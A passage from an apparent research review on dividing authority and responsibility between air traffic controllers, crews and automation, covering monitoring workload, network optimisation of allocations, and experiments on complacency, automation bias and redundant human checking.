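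The timing of the checks also matters. In the off-nominal scenario, when the crews perform three blocks and are responsible for five, the monitoring for aircraft 1 is spread across the approach. For aircraft 2 and 3, it clusters around the times when they have to slow down to keep their distance. Ijtsma and colleagues describe a similar pattern for the controller when the only mismatch concerns the entry of speeds. This mismatch produces three bursts of heavy monitoring, starting about 100, 180 and 480 seconds into the simulation.

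IJtsma, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Computational Assessment of Different Air-Ground Function Allocations*, had already simulated this type of arrival without including responsibility. Once the crews had taken over most of the functions, the extra work in the off-nominal scenario fell mainly on aircraft 2, which had to take a longer route, rather than on the aircraft with priority. A designer who checked only whether the crew with the emergency could cope would miss most of that extra work.

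### Information transfer

Primary work and monitoring produce different patterns of information transfer. Agents need to exchange the most information about the primary work when they split it fairly evenly, because each then depends on values the other has set. If one agent does all of it, that agent already has the information it needs.

An agent that performs no actions itself can still need a lot of information if it has to monitor others' actions. When the controller performs all the actions and the crews are responsible for them, the crews need no information for primary actions. But they haven't set any of the values they must check, so each check requires a transfer of information from the ground. Bhattacharyya found that the crews needed more information for monitoring in this case than for their primary work in some other allocations.

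The amount of work depends heavily on what a check involves. The case study assumes one transfer per check, and Bhattacharyya calls these results more notional than the others. In an optimisation based on the same scenario, the thesis uses two versions of monitoring as lower and upper bounds. Basic monitoring covers one indicator of whether the result is good, while complete monitoring involves as much information as the original action. For an action that uses two values to produce a third, a basic check involves one item and a complete check three. If the action occurs 40 times, the monitor handles either 40 or 120 items for the same number of mismatches.

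### Coherence

An allocation is coherent if each agent's actions belong together because they serve the same purpose and use the same information. For example, deciding how far an aircraft should turn off its route is closely connected to carrying out the turn. If the controller decides and the crew carries out the turn, the controller may have to watch the turn and revise it, and the crew then has to respond again.

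Johnson measures coherence as the percentage of functions in the model that belong entirely to one agent. The highly automated and mixed allocations both scored 67 percent (14 of 21 functions), but for different reasons. In the highly automated allocation, the automation received the controller's instructions but the pilot still had to change radio frequencies, so they shared communication. In the mixed allocation, the automation managed the route and the pilot managed the vertical profile, and each affects the other. Johnson cautions that the percentages partly reflect the modeller's choice of functions, and recommends using them only to compare allocations within one model.

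Coherence is separate from the number of mismatches. When the crews perform every action and the controller is responsible for all of them, authority is perfectly coherent but every action is mismatched. A designer could instead split closely related actions between air and ground and make each side responsible for what it does, which would avoid mismatches but leave the two sides constantly waiting for each other's information.

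Bhattacharyya's incoherent allocation interleaves the work and also makes every action a mismatch, so we can't tell from its high information transfer how much each problem contributes. The earlier study by IJtsma and colleagues left responsibility out. In that study, an incoherent allocation required the controller to receive three times as much information as the next most demanding allocation, although everyone's taskload looked reasonable, so incoherence can greatly increase information transfer even without mismatches.

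Interleaved work may also be sensitive to delays. If one agent calculates the distance to a waypoint and another uses it to guide the aircraft, the figure may be out of date by the time the second agent receives it. The simulation transfers information instantly, so it can identify where a delay might matter but not what effect the delay would have.

### What simulations with perfect agents leave out

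The agents in the air-ground studies carry out every action immediately and correctly. If the operation fails even with perfect agents, the fault must lie in the design, and training will not fix it. Because the agents are also identical, any difference in taskload comes from the allocation and not from one agent being better at the job.

But perfect agents make no errors for anyone to catch. Bhattacharyya reports that overall performance was the same in every allocation, necessarily, because every action succeeded whoever performed it. The monitoring actions used by Ijtsma and colleagues are placeholders that add to taskload and information transfer but make no comparisons and do not lead to an intervention.

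In terms of the break-even example, these simulations help estimate the cost of checking (*K*) but not the catch rate (*c*). They might show that a controller would have to perform 200 checks in 15 minutes, but not whether those checks would prevent any accidents. A mismatch can only look like a burden in these simulations, because they include the work of monitoring but not its benefit.

Even the added taskload is approximate, because the simulation counts each action as one unit, whether it means glancing at a number or resequencing three aircraft. It also adds exactly one check for each mismatched action. A real controller might look at several aircraft at once, check only now and then, or keep returning to one that seems to be in trouble, so monitoring could add more or less work than the simulation predicts.

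Treating the crew and its automation as a single agent also hides mismatches, as in the autopilot case. If each crew flew with Johnson's mostly automated allocation, every cockpit would have two mismatches, for a total of six across the three aircraft, even where the air-ground count is zero. Bhattacharyya suggests separating the pilots from the automation in later, more detailed analyses.

The evidence on workload is also narrow, since the 52 runs cover one runway, three aircraft and two scenarios. The rule for creating monitoring actions is more general, and researchers have begun to use WMC in other settings. *The Use of Computational Modeling and Simulation to Design and Evaluate* (2024) describes a demonstration of WMC for designing systems of people and automation, and there is a proposal to apply the mismatch count to weapons. Any such use requires a list of actions and a reasonable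 idea of how often each will occur. For AI agents that choose their own steps, a designer may have to get both from records of what the agents did, which would be too late to guide the initial design.

### Why the raw count misleads

The number of mismatches depends on how finely the analyst divides the work. Bhattacharyya's main list for the Schiphol study has 16 actions, not counting the physics of flight, which a separate agent handles. The list for the incoherent allocation has 19 because it includes three distance calculations as separate actions. If air and ground were each responsible for all of the other's actions, the first list would give 16 mismatches and the second 19, even though the aircraft and approach are the same.

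The count also gives the same weight to an action that happens once and one that happens many times. Suppose a controller is responsible for three things that a crew does once each: starting the descent, lowering the landing gear and landing. If each check takes three seconds, these three mismatches create nine seconds of checking. In another design, the controller is responsible only for the crew's speed adjustments, but there are 40 of them, so one mismatch creates 120 seconds of checking. An analyst could also raise that count to two, without changing the checking time, by describing a speed adjustment as two actions, calculating the speed and entering it, with a two-second check for the first and a one-second check for the second.

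| Design | Mismatches (*M*) | Monitoring actions (*W*) | Time spent monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions that occur once each | 3 | 3 | 9 seconds |
| Speed adjustment, listed as one action | 1 | 40 | 120 seconds |
| The same speed adjustment, listed as two actions | 2 | 80 | 120 seconds |

The first design looks worst by the raw count of mismatches, but it needs the least monitoring. Counting monitoring actions corrects for this by accounting for frequency, but the count still depends on how the analyst divides the work. Listing the speed adjustment as two actions, for example, doubles the number of checks. The total monitoring time stays the same either way, so it is a better measure of effort if the analyst can estimate how long each check takes. Johnson's study reported both the number of monitoring actions and their combined duration for each allocation.

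Analysts can also change the result by leaving out frequent actions. IJtsma and colleagues excluded three calculations from their taskload totals because they recur often and only trigger other actions. Without those calculations, the controller had about ten actions in 800 seconds once the crews had taken over most of the work, and the researchers suggested that the controller might lose interest. The exclusion is reasonable if a computer does the calculations, but if a person has to monitor them, the count could omit most of the work.

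None of these measures accounts for how serious an error would be. In the example, the landing gear needs a single three-second check and the speed adjustments need two minutes of attention, but missing the landing gear check could do far more damage than several small errors in speed. To compare the two designs properly, a designer would also need the error rate, the catch rate and the loss per error, as in the break-even example.

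## Designing for few mismatches or for many

A designer has to propose an allocation of authority before a simulation can score it. If every proposal scores badly, the designer has to think of another, usually by rule of thumb and trial and error. For the Schiphol case study, Bhattacharyya works with 25 actions that could each go to either the crews or the controller, which gives 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible allocations. The second half of the thesis uses a computer to search for the best one.

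The best design depends on what the designer is worried about. The crews and the controller should exchange as little information as possible if the worry is hackers, but a lot if the worry is mistakes, so that each can catch the other's errors. Bhattacharyya searches for the best design in both cases.

### Turning the operation into a network

The search needs a description of the operation that a computer can score quickly. Bhattacharyya represents the operation as a network in which each node is an action. A line, or edge, joins two actions if one uses information that the other has set. The 25 nodes cover nine kinds of action, such as choosing a speed, entering a speed and turning towards a waypoint, most repeated for each of the three aircraft.

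The weights of nodes and edges come from a single simulation run of the nominal scenario. A node's weight is the number of times its action occurs, and represents taskload. An edge's weight is the number of times information passes between its two actions. If the actions share several items of information, such as altitude and speed, the thesis adds the counts for each item.

Dividing the work between air and ground then means splitting the network into two groups. Mathematicians call this graph partitioning, and computer engineers use it to divide a calculation among several processors so that each does a fair share of the work and sends little data to the others. If an edge crosses from one group to the other, someone has to transfer the information; otherwise it stays with one agent.

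Mismatches complicate the search because each new way of dividing the network also changes it. The search assigns only authority and takes the allocation of responsibility as given. Whenever it gives an action to the side that isn't responsible for it, the responsible side gains a monitoring node with its own weight and edges.

The weights of a monitoring node's edges depend on whether the monitoring is basic, which uses one indicator per check, or complete, which uses as much information as the action itself. The thesis doesn't state which type of monitoring the search used.

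The search uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with a batch of candidate solutions. Here, each candidate is a string of 25 letters, A for air or G for ground. The algorithm scores each string, keeps the better ones, and makes new strings by combining parts of the old ones and changing a few letters at random. After many rounds the scores stop improving. This is fast, but it doesn't guarantee that the final string is the best one possible.

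### Reasons for little exchange and for a lot

Bhattacharyya's main reason for minimising the transfer of information between air and ground is the risk of hacking. If each side already has the information it needs for its own work and only a few values pass between them, an attacker has less to disrupt. Low transfer also makes communication more efficient. *Synthesis of allocations of authority in air traffic concepts of operation* (Bhattacharyya and Pritchett, 2016) presents the method with the objective of minimising this transfer.

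The reason to maximise transfer is redundancy. Bhattacharyya expects designers to choose this objective when they care about crosschecking or shared situation awareness, where agents have an overlapping, current understanding of what is happening and what comes next.

Under both objectives, a mismatch affects the score only through the transfers needed to monitor it. A small example shows why minimising transfer doesn't always produce few mismatches and maximising it doesn't always produce many.

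### A three-action illustration

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Ground is responsible for three actions, and the designer can give any of them to Air. Information passes between actions 1 and 2 four times, and between actions 2 and 3 twice. If Air performs an action, Ground has to monitor it, which takes 3 transfers for action 1, 5 for action 2 and 1 for action 3. The total number of transfers, *T*, is:

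*T* = weights of the links between Air's actions and Ground's actions + monitoring transfers for Air's actions

With three actions there are only eight allocations, so we can check them all.

| Air performs | Mismatches | Link transfers | Monitoring transfers | Total (*T*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Action 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
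| Actions 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Actions 1 and 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Actions 2 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Everything | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

A designer can minimize exchange by giving Air no actions, or maximize it by giving Air only action 2, which creates one mismatch and 11 transfers. Giving Air every action creates three mismatches but only 9 transfers, because both ends of every link are then on the same side. A single mismatch can produce from 3 to 11 transfers, depending on how closely the action is connected to the rest of the work.

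A limit on taskload can remove most of the designer's freedom. Suppose each check takes one transfer, so the monitoring figures are also the number of times each action occurs. Action 1 then occurs three times, action 2 five times and action 3 once. If neither side may perform more than five of these nine occurrences, only two allocations remain, because air must do either action 2 alone or actions 1 and 3. The lowest possible total rises from 0 to 10, while the highest stays at 11.

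The amount of exchange also depends on how thorough the monitoring is. With complete monitoring, each check would involve as much information as the action's own links, so monitoring the three actions would take 4, 6 and 2 transfers. Giving Air only action 2 would then produce 12 transfers, the same as giving it everything. A designer can't tell which of the two produces more exchange without first deciding what a check involves.

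### Sixty allocations for the Schiphol approach

Bhattacharyya combined the two objectives with the same five allocations of responsibility as in the simulations, from the controller being responsible for everything to the crews being responsible for everything. Each combination also had one of six rules about taskload:

- no limit
- equal primary work for the crews and the controller, where primary work means everything except monitoring
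- equal monitoring
- equal total work
- no more than 850 primary actions for the controller
- no more than 550 monitoring actions for the controller

That makes 60 searches, 30 for each objective. On average, the allocations that maximised transfer had nearly three times as much transfer as those that minimised it. They also had a higher total taskload, and all the extra work was monitoring.

With no limit on taskload and one side responsible for everything, the search minimised transfer by giving all the work to the responsible side, which left no mismatches and nothing to transfer. It maximised transfer by giving all the work to the other side, so that every action was a mismatch and all the transfers came from monitoring. Splitting the primary work would have added some transfers between the two sides' actions, but it would have removed mismatches that produced more.

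The taskload rules determine much of the answer before the search begins. The limit of 850 is halfway between the controller's primary load with no limit and its load when the primary work is split equally, so the primary work totals about 1,130 actions. From that total, we can calculate how much of the primary work the crews would perform if the controller were responsible for everything and each rule held exactly.

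| Rule | Crews' share when minimising transfer | Crews' share when maximising transfer |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | None | All |
| Equal primary work | Half | Half |
| Equal monitoring | None | None |
| Equal total work | All | All |
| Controller performs at most 850 | About a quarter | All |
| Controller monitors at most 550 | None | About half |

The rule of equal monitoring rules out mismatches here. The crews are responsible for nothing, so they have nothing to monitor, and the controller therefore can't monitor anything either. The rule of equal total work makes every action a mismatch, even if the designer wanted as little transfer as possible. A controller responsible for everything either performs or monitors every action, so its total is fixed, and the crews can match it only by performing all of the primary work. The thesis's allocations depart from these exact shares in places,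 so the search seems to have applied the rules only approximately.

The average of "nearly three times" therefore combines cases where the designer has complete freedom with cases where the objective makes hardly any difference. It is a poor guide to how much a designer could change the amount of transfer in another operation, which would have its own limits on taskload.

The limit of 850 is meant to represent a controller who can handle only so much work, but it can fail to serve that purpose. When the aim is to minimise transfer and the controller is responsible for everything, the limit moves about 280 actions to the crews, but the controller then has to monitor these actions. The controller's total stays at about 1,130, and the crews have more to do. To reduce the controller's work, the designer would have to move responsibility as well, which the search cannot do. When the crews are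 responsible for everything, the limit has no effect on the minimising search, because that search gives them all the work anyway.

Capping the controller's monitoring at 550 matters mainly when the aim is to maximise transfer. With this cap, the search cannot make every action a mismatch for the controller to monitor, so it assigns some actions to the controller to perform. The transfer then consists partly of monitoring and partly of ordinary coordination between the two sides' work.

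### Fewest transfers, but not fewest mismatches

Bhattacharyya's detailed results support the three-action example. Suppose the crews are responsible for the vertical profile, the aircraft's configuration, the heading and the entry of speeds, and the controller is responsible for the rest. The designer could avoid mismatches by having each side perform the actions it is responsible for. But with no taskload limit, the search for the allocation with the least transfer gave all 25 actions to the controller. That leaves at least nine mismatches, because the crews are still responsible for turning towards waypoints, joining the final descent path and entering speeds on each of the three aircraft. Keeping all the actions with the controller saved more transfers than monitoring the mismatched ones added.

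With the same allocation of responsibility, the search for the most information transfer gave all 25 actions to the crews, including at least nine for which they were already responsible. The result had at most 16 mismatches, although 25 were possible. This is probably because a controller who performs no actions needs a transfer for every check, as in the simulations, while one who performs half the work already has some of the information.

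These allocations may not be optimal. In one minimising result, the crew of aircraft 2 chooses a speed for which the controller is responsible, and the controller then enters it, although the crews are responsible for entering speeds. Two mismatches on closely connected actions look odd in a design that is supposed to avoid transfers. A computer could check by scoring all 34 million possible allocations. Larger operations would need a faster method, since each additional action doubles the number of allocations.

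Some of the results would also be awkward to use. When both sides had to do equal amounts of primary work, the search gave one side the distance-to-runway calculation for aircraft 1 and 2 and gave the other side the calculation for aircraft 3. This helps balance the amounts because the calculation occurs more often for aircraft 3, which has to keep its distance from another aircraft throughout the approach. But the controller and crews would have to remember that one aircraft follows a different procedure, and if two aircraft swapped places in the queue, the procedure might have to change with them. A designer could require that the same kind of action always go to the same side, and accept a few more transfers.

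### What a count of transfers leaves out

The allocation with zero transfers, which is supposed to be the hardest to disrupt, could amount to flying three airliners by remote control. If the controller performs every action, it has to enter speeds into the autoflight systems of three aircraft from the ground, which in practice would need a data link to each aircraft. The network doesn't count these commands as transfers because the movement of the aircraft belongs to a separate agent outside the 25 actions.

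The opposite extreme has a similar problem. The network treats the three crews as one agent, so information passed between aircraft doesn't count as a transfer. Even if the crews perform everything, the crew of aircraft 3 needs to know where the aircraft ahead is. Giving each crew its own node would turn some of the supposed zeros into positive numbers.

Even a complete count of transfers would be a poor measure of safety. In the three-action example, giving Air action 2 produces 11 transfers, but 6 of these only let the two sides do their ordinary work. A crew that receives a speed learns what the controller wants, but can't tell from the number alone whether the controller has made a mistake. The 5 monitoring transfers are more useful if the monitor has time to check them and can tell a good value from a bad one. The network includes neither condition, and its weights come from a simulation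 with perfect agents.

The number of transfers also doesn't measure exposure to attack. The thesis doesn't include an attacker or estimate what one could do. Ten routine position reports might matter less than one false instruction to descend. If all the messages use the same channel, an attacker who has broken into it can falsify them whether there are three or eleven. Reducing transfers may even remove protection, since a second agent who knows what an aircraft is supposed to do may notice a false instruction. Transfers can therefore make an attack easier to carry out and easier to detect, and the size of each effect depends on the content of the messages.

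A designer with better data could optimise for the quantities that matter. In the three-action example, suppose Ground's monitoring would prevent losses of 1 unit on action 1, 4 on action 2 and 8 on action 3, and each transfer subtracts 1 unit for effort and exposure. Giving Air action 3 alone is then worth 5 units (8 − 3), giving it everything is worth 4 (13 − 9), giving it nothing is worth 0, and giving it action 2 alone loses 7 (4 − 11). The best design has 3 transfers, so neither minimising nor maximising transfers would find it. The thesis has none of the data needed for such a calculation.

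The weights also leave out timing, because they are totals for a whole approach and don't show the bursts of monitoring that appeared in the simulations. They come from the nominal scenario, and an allocation tuned to that scenario may no longer be good when an aircraft needs priority to land.

### Later models of monitoring and coordination

As further work, Bhattacharyya proposed that designers specify how an agent should monitor each action, how often, and with what information. Researchers have since taken this up for teams of people and robots. *Computational Methodology for the Allocation of Work and Interaction in Human-Robot Teams* (IJtsma, Ma and colleagues, 2019) simulates a repair job on the outside of a spacecraft, shared by two astronauts, mission control and three robots. The study assumes that a robot can't be accountable for an outcome, so a human is responsible for everything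 the robots do, and every robotic action is a mismatch.

The humans can monitor a robot while it works or confirm the result afterwards. Mission control can only confirm the work of the robot it oversees, because its signals take ten seconds to arrive. In one comparison, an astronaut gave a robot commands and confirmed the results instead of continuously steering and watching it, while the division of the repair work stayed the same. The simulated mission went from 86 minutes to 63, because the astronaut could get on with inspections that other agents were waiting for. The agents also had to exchange 13 percent less information.

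Commands replaced steering at the same time as confirmation replaced monitoring, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to the way the astronaut checked. But the number of mismatches hadn't changed, so a designer who finds monitoring too demanding may be able to make each check easier and keep the mismatch. However, a check after the event can come too late. Such a check may suit a robot tightening screws, since someone can tighten them again, but it would be of little use for an aircraft getting too close to another one.

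The simulation software for this study can also make an agent fail, so that the team has to detect and handle the fault. This partly makes up for the lack of errors in the Schiphol network. However, the results for the spacecraft repair cover time, taskload and exchange, but not the proportion of faults that the humans catch.

IJtsma and Hargis (2025), in *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, also use a network, but add time. Their network has separate nodes for functions and for the information and physical resources those functions use. It also treats coordination as work with its own functions and resources, such as an operator's knowledge of a robot's battery level. A designer can simulate the network to see when coordination demands rise and fall, and the paper demonstrates this with a case from disaster response.

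IJtsma and Hargis recognise the same tension as the Schiphol study. They list crosschecking and error detection among the benefits of dividing work between agents, but weigh these against the effort agents must spend keeping one another informed. They also cite research showing that people coordinate more thoroughly when they have time and with less effort when they are busy. If so, a human monitor may shift between something like complete monitoring and something like basic monitoring during one operation. The fixed weights in Bhattacharyya's network would then overstate how much the monitor checks at the busiest moments.

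The network method isn't specific to aircraft. A company could draw the same kind of network for a team of AI agents and human reviewers, using software logs to count how often each agent relies on another's output. This network would have the same weakness, because message logs don't show whether a reviewer would have noticed a mistake. IJtsma and Hargis intend their newer framework for exploring early designs, not for verifying or validating them, so a designer who wants to know how many errors a responsible person will catch still has to test people.

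## Experiments on whether the responsible person catches errors

A deliberate mismatch adds protection only if the responsible agent catches errors that would otherwise get through. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s, mostly by giving volunteers a simulated job, letting the automation fail and counting the failures they notice. Most of these experiments vary something other than who is responsible, such as how the automation behaves or whether a partner is also checking. They therefore provide better evidence on how well responsible people monitor than on whether making them responsible improves their monitoring.

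### Complacency and automation bias

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people monitor automation poorly when its reliability is constant. Forty people spent four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulation. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. The participants had to notice the malfunctions that the routine missed.

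For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had a constant detection rate were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine had a changing rate. Researchers call this automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less well than they should and so miss more of its failures.

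When participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Their difficulty was evidently in watching for failures while also steering and managing fuel. This matters for mismatches because a pilot or controller who answers for another agent's work usually has other work to do as well. Taking away some of that other work might improve monitoring without changing who is responsible. It may not be enough on a long shift, though, because vigilance can decline over time even in simple watch-keeping, as Cymek, Jahn and Manzey note in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016).

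The same paper summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explain complacency as a way of allocating attention that people learn from working with reliable systems. If a hundred checks find nothing wrong, the next one seems unnecessary. On this account, a complacent monitor need not be lazy, because spending the time on other tasks almost always helps and does harm only on the rare occasion when the automation fails.

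Automation bias is a related problem, in which people use the automation's output instead of looking for information themselves. It leads to errors of omission, in which people fail to respond to a problem because the automation didn't point it out, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the automation.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which 80 students flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The students who relied only on their instruments had a much better response rate than those with the aid. An aid can therefore cause its user to catch fewer problems than they would alone. Whether the person and the aid together do worse than the person alone depends on how often the aid is right.

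### Which kind of accountability helps

If responsibility improves checking, people who expect to account for their work should make fewer of these errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in a separate experiment in 2000 by varying what participants had to account for. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. This makes sense because checking the automation is one of the main ways to make decisions more accurate.

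Wilkins's thesis on accountability lists this experiment among the evidence that accountability can improve performance. But Wilkins also notes that most research on accountability is about people dealing with other people, and surprisingly little is about how it works alongside modern technology.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays fly scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. Some pilots faced extra demands to account for their performance, but these made no significant difference. When the researchers went back over the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

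One possible explanation is that airline pilots already answer to an employer and a regulator, so an experimenter's instruction adds little, while students in a simulator start with much less at stake. The finding about felt accountability is weaker evidence than the student experiment because the researchers didn't assign the feeling. Careful pilots may both check more and be more inclined to describe themselves as accountable, without one causing the other.

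Changing who is formally responsible for a task may therefore not change how anyone monitors it. It might help if the person named had no stake in the result before, but it is less likely to help if that person was already legally accountable and was missing errors for some other reason.

### Two people monitoring the same automation

Designers sometimes respond to complacency by having two people monitor the same system. In studies published in 2000 and 2001, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared crews with individuals and found that crews had no obvious advantage in avoiding errors of omission or commission. But the 2000 study didn't measure how much each person monitored, as Cymek and colleagues point out, so crew members may have checked less because they had a partner, or checked just as much and missed the same things.

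Cymek, Jahn and Manzey therefore measured the checking directly. Thirty-six people, all but one students, spent 48 minutes in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. They ordered supplies, which required mental arithmetic, and exchanged coolant by opening and closing valves in the right sequence. They also supervised an automated system that diagnosed reaction chambers one at a time and proposed what to do. Participants had to click on two readings to check a diagnosis fully. If they didn't start a check within five seconds, the chamber disappeared from the screen.

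Some participants did all of this alone. The experimenters told the others that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same chambers and that only the pair's combined result would count. The partners couldn't talk to each other. On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner checked 85. Counting every diagnosis that either partner fully checked, pairs covered 125.

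The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, and with so few participants, the experiment doesn't establish whether a second person added anything. The reduction in each person's effort is clearer. People working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while people with a partner checked slightly less. Yet both groups reported similar motivation and feelings of liability for the task, so asking them whether they took the job seriously would not have revealed the difference.

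Psychologists call this drop in effort social loafing, and it is the shirking that Sagan warned about among guards. The control room experiment measured checks rather than caught errors, because its automation never failed. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), the automation did fail, and people who shared the monitoring and expected only the team's performance to count found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' detections combined, the pairs did no better than individuals.

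This loss is larger than the 15 percent that Bunn assumed each guard would lose when another joined. In the control room, having a partner reduced the number of checks by about 25 percent (from 112 to 85), and in the 2018 experiments the number of failures found was also 25 percent lower than for people working alone.

Whether a loss of that size cancels the benefit of a second monitor depends on how good one monitor is. Suppose a person working alone catches a share *p* of failures and each person in a pair catches 0.75*p*. If the two partners' misses are independent, the pair catches:

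1 − (1 − 0.75*p*)²

| Person alone | Each person in a pair | The pair together |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 51% |
| 60% | 45% | 70% |
| 80% | 60% | 84% |
| 90% | 68% | 89% |

A second person helps a lot if one person would miss most failures, and not at all once one person catches about 89 percent. This may partly explain why experiments on pairs disagree. In an easy task, one attentive person can catch nearly everything, so a partner has little left to find and any loafing is a net loss. In a hard task, the pair can loaf a little and still catch more failures than one person would alone.

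### What individual feedback changes

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* also included people who shared the task but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They checked and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and as pairs they did better than individuals. In an earlier experiment, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel's *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), people who shared the monitoring without individual feedback checked less than people who expected such feedback. They were also more likely to miss unexpected failures.

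These results are probably the best evidence that the way a team arranges responsibility affects how many errors it catches. Everyone who shared the task had the same screens and automation, and a supposed partner. They differed in whether anyone would know how well each had monitored.

In a mismatch, one agent is designated as responsible, but the participants in these experiments also expected someone to review how they monitored. An airline or hospital that reviews only outcomes will learn little about how well people monitor, because most days end well whether or not anyone was checking. To reproduce the experimental condition that worked, it would need to record what the responsible person checked and discuss the record with them.

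### Checking a robot's work

In the control room, two people monitored one machine. In mismatches with automation, one person more often checks the work of one machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) studied a similar arrangement in *Lean back or lean in?*. They asked 42 students to look for scratches, cracked capacitors and bad soldering on 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred, and students had to move a small square over them to bring each part into focus, which let the researchers record how much of every board each student inspected.

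The researchers used enough images to see how people work after a long run without errors, not just at the start. One group of students inspected the boards alone. The other group received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected already, with red marks around the defects. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images, but the robot missed five defects in the last 80.

Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average (85 percent), compared with 3.3 (66 percent) for students working with the robot. Yet the two groups searched for about as long, uncovered about as much of the boards, and gave similar ratings for their effort and for how responsible they felt. The researchers suspect that the students with the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed.

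The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. The paper reports a *p*-value of 0.029, which matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction of the effect, but the result is based on five defects. The groups may also have differed from the start, because students signed up for either a "human–robot collaboration" study or a "visual inspection" study.

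If the effect is real, it makes the human check less valuable but does not make the team worse than a person alone. The robot marked 91 of the experiment's 96 defects. If students left those marks in place and found 3.3 of the other five, the team found about 98 percent of all defects, while students working alone found about 80 percent. But an employer who already has the robot wants to know what the human adds, and the human's catch rate, as used in the break-even example, has fallen from 0.85 to 0.66.

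### Hiding the other inspector's answer

Inspectors may do better if they can't see what the previous inspector found. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested this with a task that resembles breast cancer screening, where two radiologists often read the same images. Participants looked for the letter E in 320 noisy images that contained many Fs. Only a tenth of the images had a target, and there were 36 targets in all.

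The first experiment was "blinded", meaning that participants who inspected second didn't see the marks of those who inspected first. Of the 60 participants, 20 worked alone and 40 believed they were each half of a pair. Their computers weren't connected, though, and Cymek combined the partners' results afterwards.

| | Working alone | Inspecting first | Inspecting second | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
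| Targets found | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| False alarms over 320 images | 1.6 | – | – | 3.0 |
| Inspection time per image | 8.0 seconds | – | – | 15.3 seconds |

People in pairs searched as long and as thoroughly as people working alone, and the small differences in how many targets each person found were not significant. The partners' misses were close to independent. If one inspector finds 50 percent of targets and the other finds 46 percent, independence predicts that the pair will find about 73 percent, and the actual figure was 71 percent.

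The pair also spent nearly twice as long on each image, so part of the gain may come from the extra searching rather than from having a different person do it. A single inspector given 15 seconds per image might have found more than 40 percent of the targets too. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to give the single inspector as much time as the pair.

In a second experiment, the second inspector in each pair could see the first inspector's marks. Seeing the marks led second inspectors to search for significantly less time than first inspectors, but they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. Pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

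Cymek compares this with an earlier pair of experiments in which participants did quality control in simulated chemical production alongside other tasks. People inspecting second checked much less and missed more defects when they could see the results of a highly reliable partner, but they didn't reduce their effort when they couldn't. In both cases the pair still found more defects than one person working alone.

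The person responsible for another agent's work usually sees the result, because they have to judge it. If the result were hidden, they would have to repeat the task, which is the duplication Woods wanted to avoid. A designer might reserve blinded checks for the few actions where an error would do the most harm, or ask the monitor to write down an answer before seeing the automation's. The experiments don't test the second option, but it would preserve some of the independence of a blinded check.

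### Attention, missing information and reliance

The remedy for a missed error depends on why the monitor missed it, which can't be determined from a log that records only the error. Mouse tracking can help by recording which readings the monitor opened. If the monitor opened the relevant reading and still missed the problem, the likely cause is inattention. If they could have opened it but didn't, they may have been busy or may have relied on the automation or a partner. If no available reading would have revealed the problem, they lacked the information.

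People can miss an error even when they look in the right place. In a 2007 study that Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch cite, most pilots looked at the display showing the automation's current mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation, so looking longer wouldn't necessarily have helped them.

In a 1993 experiment, changing the automation's reliability every ten minutes improved detection, but nobody would deliberately make an aircraft's automation less reliable. Airports achieve a similar effect by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans, so that screeners see threats more often. Cymek describes this as a way to improve the detection of real threats, which people tend to miss because they are rare. An organisation could likewise plant errors in documents or code that a person has to approve, provided it removes the errors afterwards. Planting errors in a live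 flight would be reckless, so pilots have to encounter most automation failures in a simulator.

Missing information is harder to study with these experiments because participants could always reveal the evidence they needed. The students could uncover any part of a circuit board, and the control-room operators could click on any reading. A pilot whose autopilot is rolling the aircraft too slowly to feel may have no sign of the roll unless they happen to be looking at the right instrument. The catch rates in these experiments therefore apply to monitors with adequate information, and accountability or feedback can't compensate if that information is absent.

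Even available information can take effort to get. Each full check in the control room took two clicks while other tasks waited, although each click gave the participant three more seconds. If operators skip checks that need several clicks, a designer could try showing the readings side by side before concluding that they are complacent.

People seem to rely more on another checker when that checker appears reliable. In one experiment that Cymek reviews, people proofread a document after someone else had. They spent less time and missed more errors if the previous reader had been highly reliable, but not if that reader had been less reliable. In another, participants looked for flaws in images of a copper component after a colleague had inspected them. The experimenters told only some participants that the colleague was highly experienced. This made no difference to how many flaws participants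 found, probably because they could all see that the colleague had found only 66 percent of the flaws.

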